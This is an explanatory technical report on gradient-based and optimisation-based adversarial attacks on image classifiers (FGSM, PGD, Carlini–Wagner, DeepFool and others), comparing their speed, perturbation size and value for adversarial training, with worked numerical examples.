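# Fast gradient attacks and slow optimisation attacks in adversarial training: speed, perturbation size and resulting robustness

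## Adversarial training and the two kinds of attack it can use

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model robust by attacking it during training and teaching it the right answers on the attacked inputs. These inputs, called adversarial examples, are ordinary inputs that someone has changed slightly so that a model gets them wrong. The change is called the perturbation, and in image recognition it can be too small for a person to notice. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) traces attacks on trained models back to 2004, when researchers fooled spam filters by editing e-mails. About ten years later, Christian Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" and found that deep neural networks misclassify images after surprisingly small changes.

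Adversarial training keeps needing new adversarial examples, because every update changes the model, and an image that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones. One kind of attack generates these examples by taking one or a few steps along the model's gradient. Another searches for the smallest perturbation that fools the model, which usually takes longer. Most of the research is on image classifiers, which is also where the terms come from.

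### Classifiers, gradients and distances

An image classifier takes an image and returns a label. The image enters as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. The network turns this list into one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to one and serve as probabilities, and the classifier returns the class with the highest probability.

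The loss measures how wrong the output is, given the true label. Classifiers mostly use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class. This loss is about 0.69 when that probability is one half and about 4.6 when it is one in a hundred. Ordinary training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights and changes the weights slightly to reduce the loss. An attacker with full access to the model can instead keep the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the same loss with respect to the image. This input gradient has one entry per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases.

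Computing the input gradient takes one forward run and one backward run through the network, which together make one gradient pass. This report measures the computation an attack needs in gradient passes. Some papers, such as *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark covering 102 attack implementations, count forward and backward runs separately. Its cap of 2,000 runs therefore allows 1,000 gradient passes.

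A classifier divides the space of all possible images into regions, each with its own label. The decision boundary is the set of points where two classes tie for the highest logit, and an attack succeeds when it moves an image across this boundary. The distance the image must move depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, however many values change.

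The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms can rank the same perturbations in opposite order. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers. Shifting every number by 8/255 gives a perturbation of ℓ∞ size 0.03 and ℓ2 size 1.74. Moving a single number from 0 to 1 gives a size of 1 in both norms. The first perturbation is about 32 times smaller than the second under ℓ∞ but 1.7 times larger under ℓ2, so a perturbation size means little without its norm. Carlini and Wagner (2016) concede in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that neither norm matches human perception exactly, and they use both because earlier work did.

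### The training objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, express adversarial training as one problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an image, y for its true label, δ for the perturbation, L for the loss and E for the average over the data. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest perturbation size the attacker may use, measured in a stated norm. In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most for each image. In the outer minimisation, the trainer looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average. When ε is zero, the formula reduces to ordinary training.

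In each training step, the trainer draws a batch of images and freezes the weights. An attack then perturbs each image, keeping the perturbation within the budget and every pixel value between 0 and 1. The perturbed images replace the originals but keep the true labels. The trainer then unfreezes the weights and updates them with a normal gradient descent step on the loss for the perturbed batch. The next batch needs a new attack on the updated weights. Some recipes mix clean images into the batch, while Mądry and colleagues train only on perturbed ones.

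If the attack found the maximum loss, a low value of the objective would guarantee that no permitted perturbation could produce a high loss. But a deep network's loss has many separate peaks as a function of the image, and an attack returns one point, whose loss is at or below the highest peak. With a weak attack, training therefore minimises an underestimate of the maximum loss.

Mądry and colleagues examined the size of the underestimate with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small gradient steps and returns to the permitted region after each. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images. The peaks it reached lay far apart, but their losses were nearly equal, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, though they acknowledged that there might be isolated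 higher peaks that gradient steps do not reach. According to Serban and colleagues, Uri Shaham and co-workers had earlier judged the inner problem intractable and settled for a single gradient step.

### Highest loss or smallest perturbation

An attacker can set out to solve either of two problems:

- Fixed budget: maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.
- Smallest perturbation: minimise ‖δ‖ subject to the model giving x + δ a different label from x.

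The solution to the smallest-perturbation problem is the minimal perturbation, and its size is the image's margin, the distance from the image to the decision boundary. Under ℓ2, the minimal perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle and ends exactly on it. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) uses this geometry to build a faster attack.

The margin links the two problems, because some perturbation within the budget ε changes the answer if the margin is smaller than ε, and none does if it is larger. Knowing the margin therefore tells us, for every budget, whether an attack can succeed, whereas a fixed-budget attack tests only one budget.

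For training, though, the two attacks produce quite different examples. Take an image with a margin of 0.5 and a budget of 1. A fixed-budget attack will typically use the whole budget and end well inside the wrong region, where the model is confidently wrong and the loss is high. A smallest-perturbation attack stops at 0.5, where the model gives the true class and its rival equal probability; with only two classes, the loss there is 0.69. If the margin is 2 instead, the fixed-budget attack cannot change the answer, but it still returns the permitted perturbation with the highest loss it can find. The smallest-perturbation attack returns a perturbation twice as large as the budget. Only the fixed-budget problem appears in the training objective, so anyone who wants to train on minimal perturbations has to rescale them, clip them to the budget or change the objective.

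Cinà and colleagues treat the two problems as different ways of trading off a small perturbation against a high-confidence misclassification. An attack built for one problem can also be used for the other. In their benchmark, they ran fixed-budget attacks repeatedly at different values of ε to find the smallest at which each attack succeeded. APGD, a descendant of PGD designed for a fixed budget, was among the best attacks at finding small ℓ∞ perturbations on CIFAR-10 when used this way.

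### Sensitivity analysis and optimisation

Serban and colleagues sort attacks by the kind of algorithm. An optimisation attack, in their scheme, uses an optimisation method to search for the minimal perturbation, or solves some variant of that problem. A sensitivity-analysis attack works out how much each input feature contributes to the output and then perturbs the features that matter most. (A third class, generative attacks, trains a second network to produce adversarial examples.)

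They classify the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), projected gradient descent (PGD) and the saliency-map attack as sensitivity analysis. FGSM takes one step of size ε along the sign of the loss gradient, while the saliency-map attack alters the pixels that most influence the output. They classify L-BFGS, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack as optimisation. L-BFGS, the attack that Szegedy's group used, is named after a standard numerical optimiser. DeepFool repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps towards the nearest decision boundary. The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises perturbation size and a misclassification term together.

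| Attack | Class in the 2020 survey | Strength rating | Complexity rating | What it aims for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Sensitivity analysis | Low | Low | High loss within a budget |
| PGD | Sensitivity analysis | High | Medium | High loss within a budget |
| Saliency map | Sensitivity analysis | Low | High | A wrong label from a few pixels, under a cap |
| Elastic-net | Sensitivity analysis | High | High | Smallest perturbation |
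| L-BFGS | Optimisation | High | High | Smallest perturbation |
| DeepFool | Optimisation | Low | High | Smallest perturbation |
| Carlini–Wagner | Optimisation | High | High | Smallest perturbation |

Serban and colleagues use this classification to argue that sensitivity-analysis attacks fit more easily into a training loop, because they are generally faster and use tools that anyone training a network already has, but that they are often less precise.

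The claim is a generalisation from the literature, and the ratings behind it are coarse grades, not timings. The grades vary considerably within the first class. FGSM needs little computation, but the saliency-map attack needs the derivative of the network's outputs with respect to every pixel, which takes a lot of computation on large images. The strength grade averages several things and does not measure perturbation size. Untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong label, receive lower strength grades, which probably explains DeepFool's low score. DeepFool is not especially slow either. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report that it typically finds an adversarial example in fewer than four iterations.

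The survey uses "precise" to mean close to the minimal perturbation, which FGSM and PGD do not try to find. Carlini and Wagner note that FGSM was designed for speed, not to produce the closest adversarial example. A PGD perturbation that uses its full budget is imprecise in this sense, but it may still solve the inner maximisation very well.

### Where the line is disputed

The boundary between the two classes is hard to justify technically. Serban and colleagues themselves write that all attacks rely on optimisation in some form. PGD is the clearest case, since Mądry and colleagues chose it because it is the standard method for large constrained optimisation problems, and Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues give it as an example of a general-purpose optimiser.

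*Adversarial Examples*, an earlier preprint by Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), listed PGD as an optimisation attack and named it and Carlini–Wagner as the two most powerful attacks. By 2020 they had moved PGD out of that class, along with an attack by Ruitong Huang and colleagues. The preprint's placement of Huang's attack was inconsistent, because under the ℓ∞ norm one version of it is identical to FGSM, which the preprint had put in the other class.

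The elastic-net attack presents the opposite problem. It adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute changes to the Carlini–Wagner objective, and without that penalty it would be an optimisation attack by any definition. Serban and colleagues classify it under sensitivity analysis and call it a "bridge" between sensitivity analysis and optimisation.

Later authors mostly avoid the problem by sorting attacks by objective. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues separate bounded-norm attacks, such as FGSM and PGD, from minimum-norm attacks, such as DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. Cinà and colleagues make the same distinction but call the two groups FixedBudget and MinNorm. This division is clearer because an attack's objective is evident from its definition, while "finding sensitive features" and "optimising" often describe the same gradient step.

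For the attacks that matter most in training, the two divisions happen to agree, with FGSM and PGD in one group and L-BFGS, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner in the other. Below, "sensitivity-analysis attack" and "optimisation attack" keep their 2020 meanings, with PGD among the former. The division by objective is more useful for explaining how large a perturbation is, or how far past the boundary a training example lies. A PGD perturbation is larger than a DeepFool one mainly because PGD can use a set perturbation budget, and calling one of them an optimiser doesn't explain the difference.

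### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Clean accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly without an attack. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack with a stated norm and budget ε. The two are equal at ε = 0, and robust accuracy falls as ε grows. Ideally, robust accuracy would equal the share of images that the model classifies correctly with a margin greater than ε.

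Attacks used in practice can miss some adversarial examples, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. The measured figure can vary widely with the choice of attack. Mądry and colleagues report 46% for their CIFAR-10 model against the strongest attacks they tried with full access to the network, and more than 64% against weaker attacks without such access.

The bound is sometimes useless. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then built stronger attacks and found adversarial examples for every image they tried. A common cause of such false robustness is gradient masking, where adversarial examples still exist but following the model's gradients doesn't lead the attack to them.

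Researchers therefore prefer to measure robustness with several attacks. They usually use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks that Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. The result is still an upper bound, but a tighter one than any of the four would give alone. Because the set is fixed, researchers can compare models from different papers if the norm and budget match.

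## How sensitivity-analysis attacks compute a perturbation

FGSM, the fastest attack in this class, replaces the loss with a linear approximation and solves the simplified problem exactly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* to make adversarial training practical, since L-BFGS was too slow to run inside a training loop.

### Deriving FGSM

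Write g for the input gradient at the clean image and d for the number of pixel values. For a small perturbation δ, the loss is approximately

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

The attacker can't change the clean loss, so only the sum matters. Under an ℓ∞ budget, each δᵢ can take any value between −ε and ε, whatever the others do. The sum is therefore largest when every term is as large as possible, which means moving a pixel value up by ε where its gradient is positive and down by ε where it is negative:

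δ = ε · sign(g)

The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. A pixel value with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient. The attack then clips the result so that every value stays between 0 and 1. The computation takes one gradient pass.

An ℓ2 budget limits the combined size of all the pixel changes, so changing one pixel more leaves less for the others. The best perturbation then points along the gradient, δ = ε · g/‖g‖₂, with a predicted rise in the loss of ε‖g‖₂. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists this version as "Fast Gradient L2".

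Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021) argue in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* that taking the sign of the gradient distorts the direction of the step. In their two-dimensional example, the gradient is (0.5, 0.1), and the sign step points 33.7° away from it. With an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 1, the sign step is (1, 1), and its predicted rise in loss is 0.6. The longest step along the gradient within the same budget is (1, 0.2), with a predicted rise of 0.52. The sign step has the larger predicted rise because it is longer (1.41 against 1.02 in Euclidean length), but this advantage depends on the loss staying linear over the extra length. Most of their experiments transfer the attack to models whose gradients the attacker cannot see, so they don't show which step is better for training.

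### The linearity argument

Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such a small step can fool a model by starting with a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. If the attacker shifts each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, every shift moves the output in the same direction. With n inputs and an average absolute weight of m, the output moves by ε·m·n.

For a linear model with the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 picture, an average weight size of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the attack shifts the output by 0.0314 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96. In a two-class logistic regression, a shift of that size can lower a probability from 0.60 to 0.36, which changes the predicted class. Random noise of the same ℓ∞ size has a much smaller effect because most of the changes cancel out. If every weight has size 0.01 and each input moves up or down by ε at random, the output typically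 shifts by about 0.017, roughly 1/55 of the attack's shift. Doubling the number of inputs would double the attack's shift at the same ℓ∞ size if the average weight size stayed the same.

For logistic regression, FGSM finds the exact worst-case perturbation within its budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell threes from sevens in MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and FGSM raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. That budget is a quarter of the full brightness range, but people can still read the digits because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white. They argued that deep networks should also be vulnerable, since designers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easy to train. At the same budget, their deep MNIST network misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM examples.

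The attack's success is only indirect evidence for the explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests it directly. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network is exactly linear inside each of many small regions of image space, and its slope changes at the borders. The line from an image to its FGSM example crossed many regions, and tended to cross more than lines in random directions did. This rules out exact linearity around the image, but it doesn't show how much the slope changes, because neighbouring regions can have nearly equal slopes. FGSM can still work if most gradient entries keep their sign along the step.

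### The saliency-map attack

FGSM changes every pixel slightly. The attack that Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, designed instead changes a few pixels as much as possible, and it aims for a particular wrong class t. It repeats three steps:

1. Compute the forward derivative, a matrix that gives the rate at which each class output changes with each pixel.
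2. Score the pixels. Let α be the derivative of the target class's output with respect to a pixel, and β the sum of the derivatives of all the other outputs. The score is α·|β| if α is positive and β is negative, and zero otherwise. A high score means that brightening the pixel raises the target class and lowers the others.
3. Brighten the best pixels, and stop when the network returns class t or the number of changed pixels reaches a cap.

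Few single pixels meet both conditions in the second step, so Papernot and colleagues score pairs. In their example, one pixel has α = 5 and β = 0.1, and another has α = −0.5 and β = −6. Each pixel alone scores zero, but the pair has α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, which gives a score of about 26.6.

The attack was tested on LeNet, an early convolutional network, using MNIST images of 784 pixels. Each iteration set two pixels to full brightness, and the attack could change at most 14.5% of the pixels, which allowed 56 iterations. It made the network predict the chosen class in 97.1% of 270,000 attempts, changing 32 pixels on average when it succeeded, and took less than a second per image. The search is greedy and never restores a pixel, so changing fewer pixels might also have worked.

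The computation grows quickly with the size of the input and the number of classes. The forward derivative has one entry for each combination of input value and class, which gives 7,840 entries for MNIST. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 classes, a typical input of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours gives about 150 million. With standard software, filling the matrix takes one backward run per class. Two backward runs could be enough, however, because the score uses only the target class's derivative and the sum of the other classes' derivatives.

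The search over pairs is harder to avoid. An MNIST image has about 307,000 pairs of pixels, a CIFAR-10 image has 4.7 million pairs of values and the ImageNet input has 11 billion. The attack repeats the search at every iteration, and changing a similar share of a larger image usually takes more iterations. Papernot and colleagues found that building the saliency maps was the most computationally intensive part of their attack.

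Setting pixels to full brightness usually exceeds an ℓ∞ budget such as 8/255, so the attack is better suited to a limit on the number of changed pixels.

### Iterative FGSM and PGD

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, extended FGSM by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. Starting from the clean image x₀ = x, their basic iterative method computes

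xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The step size is α, and Clip keeps each pixel value within ε of the original and within the valid brightness range. On a scale of 0 to 255, they set α to 1 and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. At ε = 8 this gives ten steps, so a pixel value can move one early step in the wrong direction and still end up ε away from the original. Cheng and colleagues describe a common variant with T steps of size ε/T, in which a pixel value changes by the full ε only if its gradient has the same sign at every step.

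PGD, in the version that Mądry and colleagues use for training, adds a random starting point:

1. Draw a starting perturbation δ at random, with every entry between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ.
3. Add α times the sign of the gradient to δ.
4. Project: cut every entry of δ back to between −ε and ε, and every value of x + δ back to between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times and return the last δ.

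The attack increases the loss, and is called descent because this is the same as descending the negative loss. For an ℓ2 budget, the step is α · g/‖g‖₂, and the projection shrinks δ to length ε whenever δ is longer than ε.

| Attack and data | Budget ε | Step size | Steps | Furthest a value can travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM, ImageNet | 16 of 255 | 1 of 255 | 20 | 1.25ε |
| PGD, MNIST | 0.3 of 1 | 0.01 of 1 | 40 | 1.33ε |
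| PGD, CIFAR-10 | 8 of 255 | 2 of 255 | 7 | 1.75ε |

The step sizes must add up to more than ε, or the attack may not reach the edge of the budget even when the gradient always points the same way. A random start can require a larger total, since a value may have to cross almost the whole range from −ε to ε. More steps generally raise the loss, but by less and less, and Mądry and colleagues saw it level off after a small number of steps. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model kept 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

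They run PGD only once per image in each training step, because the next pass through the data draws a new starting point anyway.

### What the attacks return

FGSM normally moves every pixel value with a nonzero gradient by exactly ε, the whole budget, though clipping to the valid brightness range can shorten the move. This puts the perturbation at a corner of the permitted region, where its ℓ2 length is ε√d, the greatest possible for that ℓ∞ budget. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) shows that a random start shortens the perturbation on average. At ε = 8/255 with a step of 1.25ε, the expected length falls from 8/255·√d to roughly 7/255·√d, a difference that matters when single-step training fails.

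PGD can end anywhere in the permitted region. On CIFAR-10 with the settings above, a value that starts at −8 and moves up seven times finishes at +6, short of the limit. Other values go back and forth as their gradients change sign. But the objective has no term for perturbation size, so PGD shrinks the perturbation only when that raises the loss, and it continues after the label has changed.

An FGSM or PGD attack that succeeds at ε = 8/255 does not show whether the image's ℓ∞ margin is close to that budget or a tenth of it. By contrast, the saliency-map attack stops as soon as it reaches the target class.

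### How curvature makes a long step miss

Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out that FGSM is guaranteed to find the best perturbation if the gradient is constant throughout the permitted region. If the gradient changes within that region, the loss is curved, and one long step can produce a perturbation much weaker than the best one.

Suppose an image has two pixel values, and perturbing them by a and b changes the loss by a + b(2a − 0.5). The gradient is (1 + 2b, 2a − 0.5), which is (1, −0.5) at the clean image. With ε = 1, FGSM perturbs the image by (1, −1), for which the linear approximation gives a rise in loss of 1.5. But the second gradient entry turns positive once a passes 0.25, so FGSM has moved b in the wrong direction. The loss falls by 0.5, which makes the perturbed image easier for the model than the clean one.

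Now take seven steps of 0.25, the same proportions as Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 attack, starting from the clean image for simplicity:

| Point | a | b | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After step 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| After step 2 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.38 |
| After step 3 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| After step 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.38 |
| After step 5 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.75 |
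| After step 6 | 1 | 0.75 | 2.13 |
| After step 7 | 1 | 1 | 2.50 |
| FGSM, one step | 1 | −1 | −0.50 |

The short steps first move b in the same wrong direction, but new gradients correct this by the third step, and the attack reaches the highest loss in the permitted region. The loss also has a lower peak at (−1, −1), where it rises by 1.5. A run that starts close to this peak will stay there, so several random starts give an attacker a better chance of finding the higher one.

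The error of a straight-line approximation grows with the square of the step length. If one long step is split into ten equal steps, each has about a hundredth of the long step's error, so the total error is about a tenth as large. The ten steps require ten gradient passes instead of one.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) compared single-step and multi-step perturbations on an ordinary ImageNet network and found an average cosine similarity of 0.13, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. It also found that an attack that takes its gradient at an image can miss a much steeper direction because the loss curves sharply nearby. Taking a small random step before computing the gradient made the single-step attack stronger at the same total ℓ∞ size. Mądry and colleagues found that PGD perturbations correlate less with the initial gradient as the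 budget grows, and some point against it. At small budgets, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM finds nearly the same perturbation as PGD.

Larger budgets cause another problem for FGSM, because it changes every pixel by the full budget. Kurakin and colleagues tested it on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. It halved their network's accuracy at ε = 2 on the 255 scale, but accuracy then stayed roughly level until ε = 32. Accuracy approached zero at ε = 128, by which point people could no longer recognise the images either. The iterative version fooled the network more often for budgets below 48 and left the images' content intact.

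Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, measured curvature by comparing gradients at points a set distance apart. A ReLU network has no curvature inside a single linear region, but this comparison captures the bends that build up across many regions. Their analysis, which treats the loss as quadratic, also shows that curvature can bring the decision boundary closer. If the loss must rise by 1 to change the answer and its initial slope is 1, the minimal ℓ2 perturbation has length 1 when the loss is linear and 0.5 when its curvature in the same direction is 4.

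This is compatible with Goodfellow's view that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, although Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues present the two as opposites. Many small slopes can add up to a large change even if the loss is linear, and for a given slope, upward curvature makes the model even easier to fool.

They then attacked a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 4/255, before and after fine-tuning it on adversarial examples. The original network kept 38.0% accuracy under FGSM but only 0.5% under seven steps of PGD and 0.2% under twenty. Fine-tuning greatly reduced the curvature, and accuracy rose to 61.0% under FGSM, 57.2% under seven steps of PGD and 56.9% under twenty, so FGSM's single step was now almost as effective as twenty steps of PGD.

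## How optimisation attacks search for the smallest perturbation

FGSM and PGD keep the perturbation within a size limit chosen in advance, while an optimisation attack must also find how large the perturbation needs to be. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) explain in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* why this is harder. If a step takes the perturbation past a fixed limit, the attack can shorten or clip it. When the constraint is instead that the model must misclassify the image, no simple formula gives the nearest image that satisfies it.

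L-BFGS and Carlini–Wagner turn the misclassification constraint into a penalty. DeepFool and SuperDeepFool approximate the decision boundary with a flat one, for which a formula gives the smallest perturbation. DDN and FMN change the perturbation budget while they run.

We can check most of these methods by hand on a model with only two input pixels. It computes f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ − 2, the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the wrong one, so its answer is correct when f is positive. The image is (1, 1), two white pixels, where f = 2. The decision boundary is the line 3x₁ + x₂ = 2. The smallest ℓ2 perturbation that reaches it is (−0.6, −0.2), which has length 0.63 and moves the image to (0.4, 0.8), where f = 0.

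### L-BFGS and the penalty constant

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, chose a wrong class l and looked for the shortest perturbation r that makes the network return l, with every pixel value of x + r between 0 and 1. They could not solve this problem exactly, so they minimised a sum of two terms:

c‖r‖ + L(θ, x + r, l), subject to 0 ≤ x + r ≤ 1

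Minimising the loss moves the image towards class l, while the first term keeps the perturbation small. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. L-BFGS minimises their sum, using recent gradients to estimate the curvature of the objective and choose better steps than plain gradient descent. Szegedy and colleagues used a version that accepts lower and upper limits on each variable, to keep each pixel within its valid range (the "box constraint").

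The right value of c is not known in advance. If c is too large, the perturbation is too small to change the network's answer. If c is too small, the loss dominates and the attack pushes the input further into the wrong region than necessary. The attack therefore solves the whole minimisation for one value of c, adjusts c and repeats. In the formula used by Szegedy and colleagues, c multiplies the size term, so the smallest perturbation comes from the largest c that still produces class l, although they write that they search for the minimum c that works.

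In the two-pixel model, the result is sensitive to c. With cross-entropy as the loss and the length squared, as in Carlini and Wagner's restatement of the attack, c = 1.25 gives exactly the minimal perturbation. With c = 2, the perturbation has length 0.49 and the model still classifies the input correctly. With c = 0.5, it has length 0.92, which is 45% longer than the minimum.

L-BFGS only approximates the smallest perturbation because the loss of a neural network is not convex, so it can have separate valleys in which an optimiser gets stuck. If the loss were convex, this method would find the exact minimum. Even with the approximation, for every image they tried, Szegedy and colleagues found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original.

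### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner kept the penalty but changed the loss, the treatment of the pixel range and the optimiser. Their ℓ2 attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · h(x + δ), where h(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Here Z is the logits and t is the target class. The inner difference is the largest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. With κ = 0, their usual setting, h falls to zero when these two logits are equal and stays there if the target's logit rises further, so the attack gains nothing by raising it more. A larger κ produces adversarial examples that the model misclassifies with more confidence. Since c now multiplies the loss term, the attack looks for the smallest c that lets it succeed.

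On the two-pixel model, any c of at least 0.4 gives the minimal perturbation, whereas cross-entropy needed one exact value. With c = 0.3, the attack stops at f = 0.5, before it reaches the boundary.

Carlini and Wagner chose the logit difference after testing seven losses on MNIST. With randomly chosen target classes, attacks using this loss succeeded on every image, with an average ℓ2 perturbation of 3.47. Attacks using cross-entropy also succeeded on every image, but their perturbations averaged 4.35. When the difference was computed from probabilities instead of logits, attacks succeeded on only 44% of the images.

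They explain the result by following the straight line from an image to its adversarial example. The target class's logit rises almost linearly along this line, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the clean image and steep near the boundary. For one loss computed from probabilities, they report an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ near the clean image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. The attack can only start moving if c is larger than the inverse of the gradient, which is about a million at the clean image but only 2 near the boundary. With c at a million, the size of the perturbation has almost no influence on the attack once the gradient has grown, and the attack moves in whatever direction lowers the loss fastest. The gradient of a logit difference changes much less along the line, so a single constant can work for the whole run.

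To keep the pixel values valid, the attack optimises a new variable w in place of δ:

x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

The function tanh lies between −1 and 1, so every w gives a valid pixel value. For example, w = 0 gives 0.5, w = 2 gives 0.98 and w = −2 gives 0.02. A value of exactly 0 or 1 would require an infinite w, so Carlini and Wagner change the scale slightly to avoid this.

They also tried two kinds of clipping. Clipping the image after each step disturbs optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next, because it changes the image the optimiser produced. Clipping inside the objective can leave a pixel stuck, since its gradient is zero once it has passed the limit. With the logit difference, however, the choice had little effect on the average perturbation size, which was 3.47 with tanh, 3.41 with clipping after each step and 4.11 with clipping inside the objective.

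The change of variable lets the attack use any standard optimiser. Carlini and Wagner chose Adam, which adapts the step size for each variable. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally small perturbations, but Adam found them faster.

The search for c multiplies the computation the attack needs. When comparing loss functions, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 steps of binary search with 10,000 Adam iterations each, or up to 200,000 gradient passes for one image and one target class. They note that 1,000 iterations usually come within 5% of the best result. Rony and colleagues describe the usual setting as nine search steps of 10,000 iterations each, with early stopping.

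A fixed c would avoid the search but suit few images. Rony and colleagues found that the best value on MNIST ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000, and that adversarially trained models often needed larger values than ordinary ones. A value of c tuned at the start of adversarial training could therefore become unsuitable as the model changes.

Even the full search doesn't guarantee the minimal perturbation, because gradient descent can stop at a local minimum. Carlini and Wagner reduce this risk by running the attack from several random points near the image. The perturbations are so small that the image can stop fooling the model when its pixels are rounded to the 256 brightness levels of a stored image. When that happens, the attack changes single pixel values by one level until the image fools the model again.

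The ℓ∞ norm needs a different penalty because it depends only on the largest change. Gradient descent reduces that change while another grows past it, and the two can keep alternating. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change larger than a threshold τ. Each time the attack brings all the changes below τ, it lowers τ by a tenth and runs again. It stops when it can't bring them all below τ.

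### DeepFool: stepping to a linearised boundary

For a linear model, no search is needed. Let f(x) = w·x + b, where w now stands for the model's weights. To reach the boundary, the perturbation r has to satisfy w·r = −f(x). Any part of r at right angles to w makes r longer without changing f, so the shortest solution lies along w:

r = −( f(x) / ‖w‖₂² ) · w

The perturbation r has length |f(x)|/‖w‖₂. In the two-pixel example, w = (3, 1) and ‖w‖₂² = 10, so r = −0.2 × (3, 1) = (−0.6, −0.2).

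*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) applies this formula to deep networks by treating the network as linear around the current image, with the gradient of f in place of w. After each step, the attack recomputes f and its gradient at the new point, and repeats until the label changes. For two classes, this is a form of Newton's method for finding a zero of a function.

With more than two classes, DeepFool applies the formula to every rival class. It estimates the distance to the boundary with class k by dividing the gap between the current class's logit and class k's logit by the length of the difference between their gradients. The attack then steps towards the nearest boundary. The nearest rival isn't always the class with the second-highest logit. For example, a class that trails by 2 with a gradient difference of length 4 is 0.5 away, while a class that trails by 1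 with a gradient difference of length 1 is 1 away.

DeepFool has no penalty constant or budget to tune. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that it is greedy and may miss the minimal perturbation.

### Why DeepFool overshoots

Part of the overshoot is deliberate. For example, if f(x) = x² − 0.25 and a single pixel starts at 1, the boundary is at 0.5 and DeepFool's steps move the pixel to 0.625, 0.5125 and 0.5002. The pixel gets ever closer to the boundary but never crosses it, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1.02, which here moves the pixel to 0.49.

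When the slope gets steeper along the way, DeepFool can overshoot by much more. In the earlier example with an initial slope of 1 and a curvature of 4, the boundary is 0.5 away, but the linear formula gives a step of length 1. The step ends well inside the wrong region, and the attack stops there because the label has changed. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested for this overshoot by shrinking DeepFool's perturbations on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Most still fooled the network until they were shortened by about a tenth.

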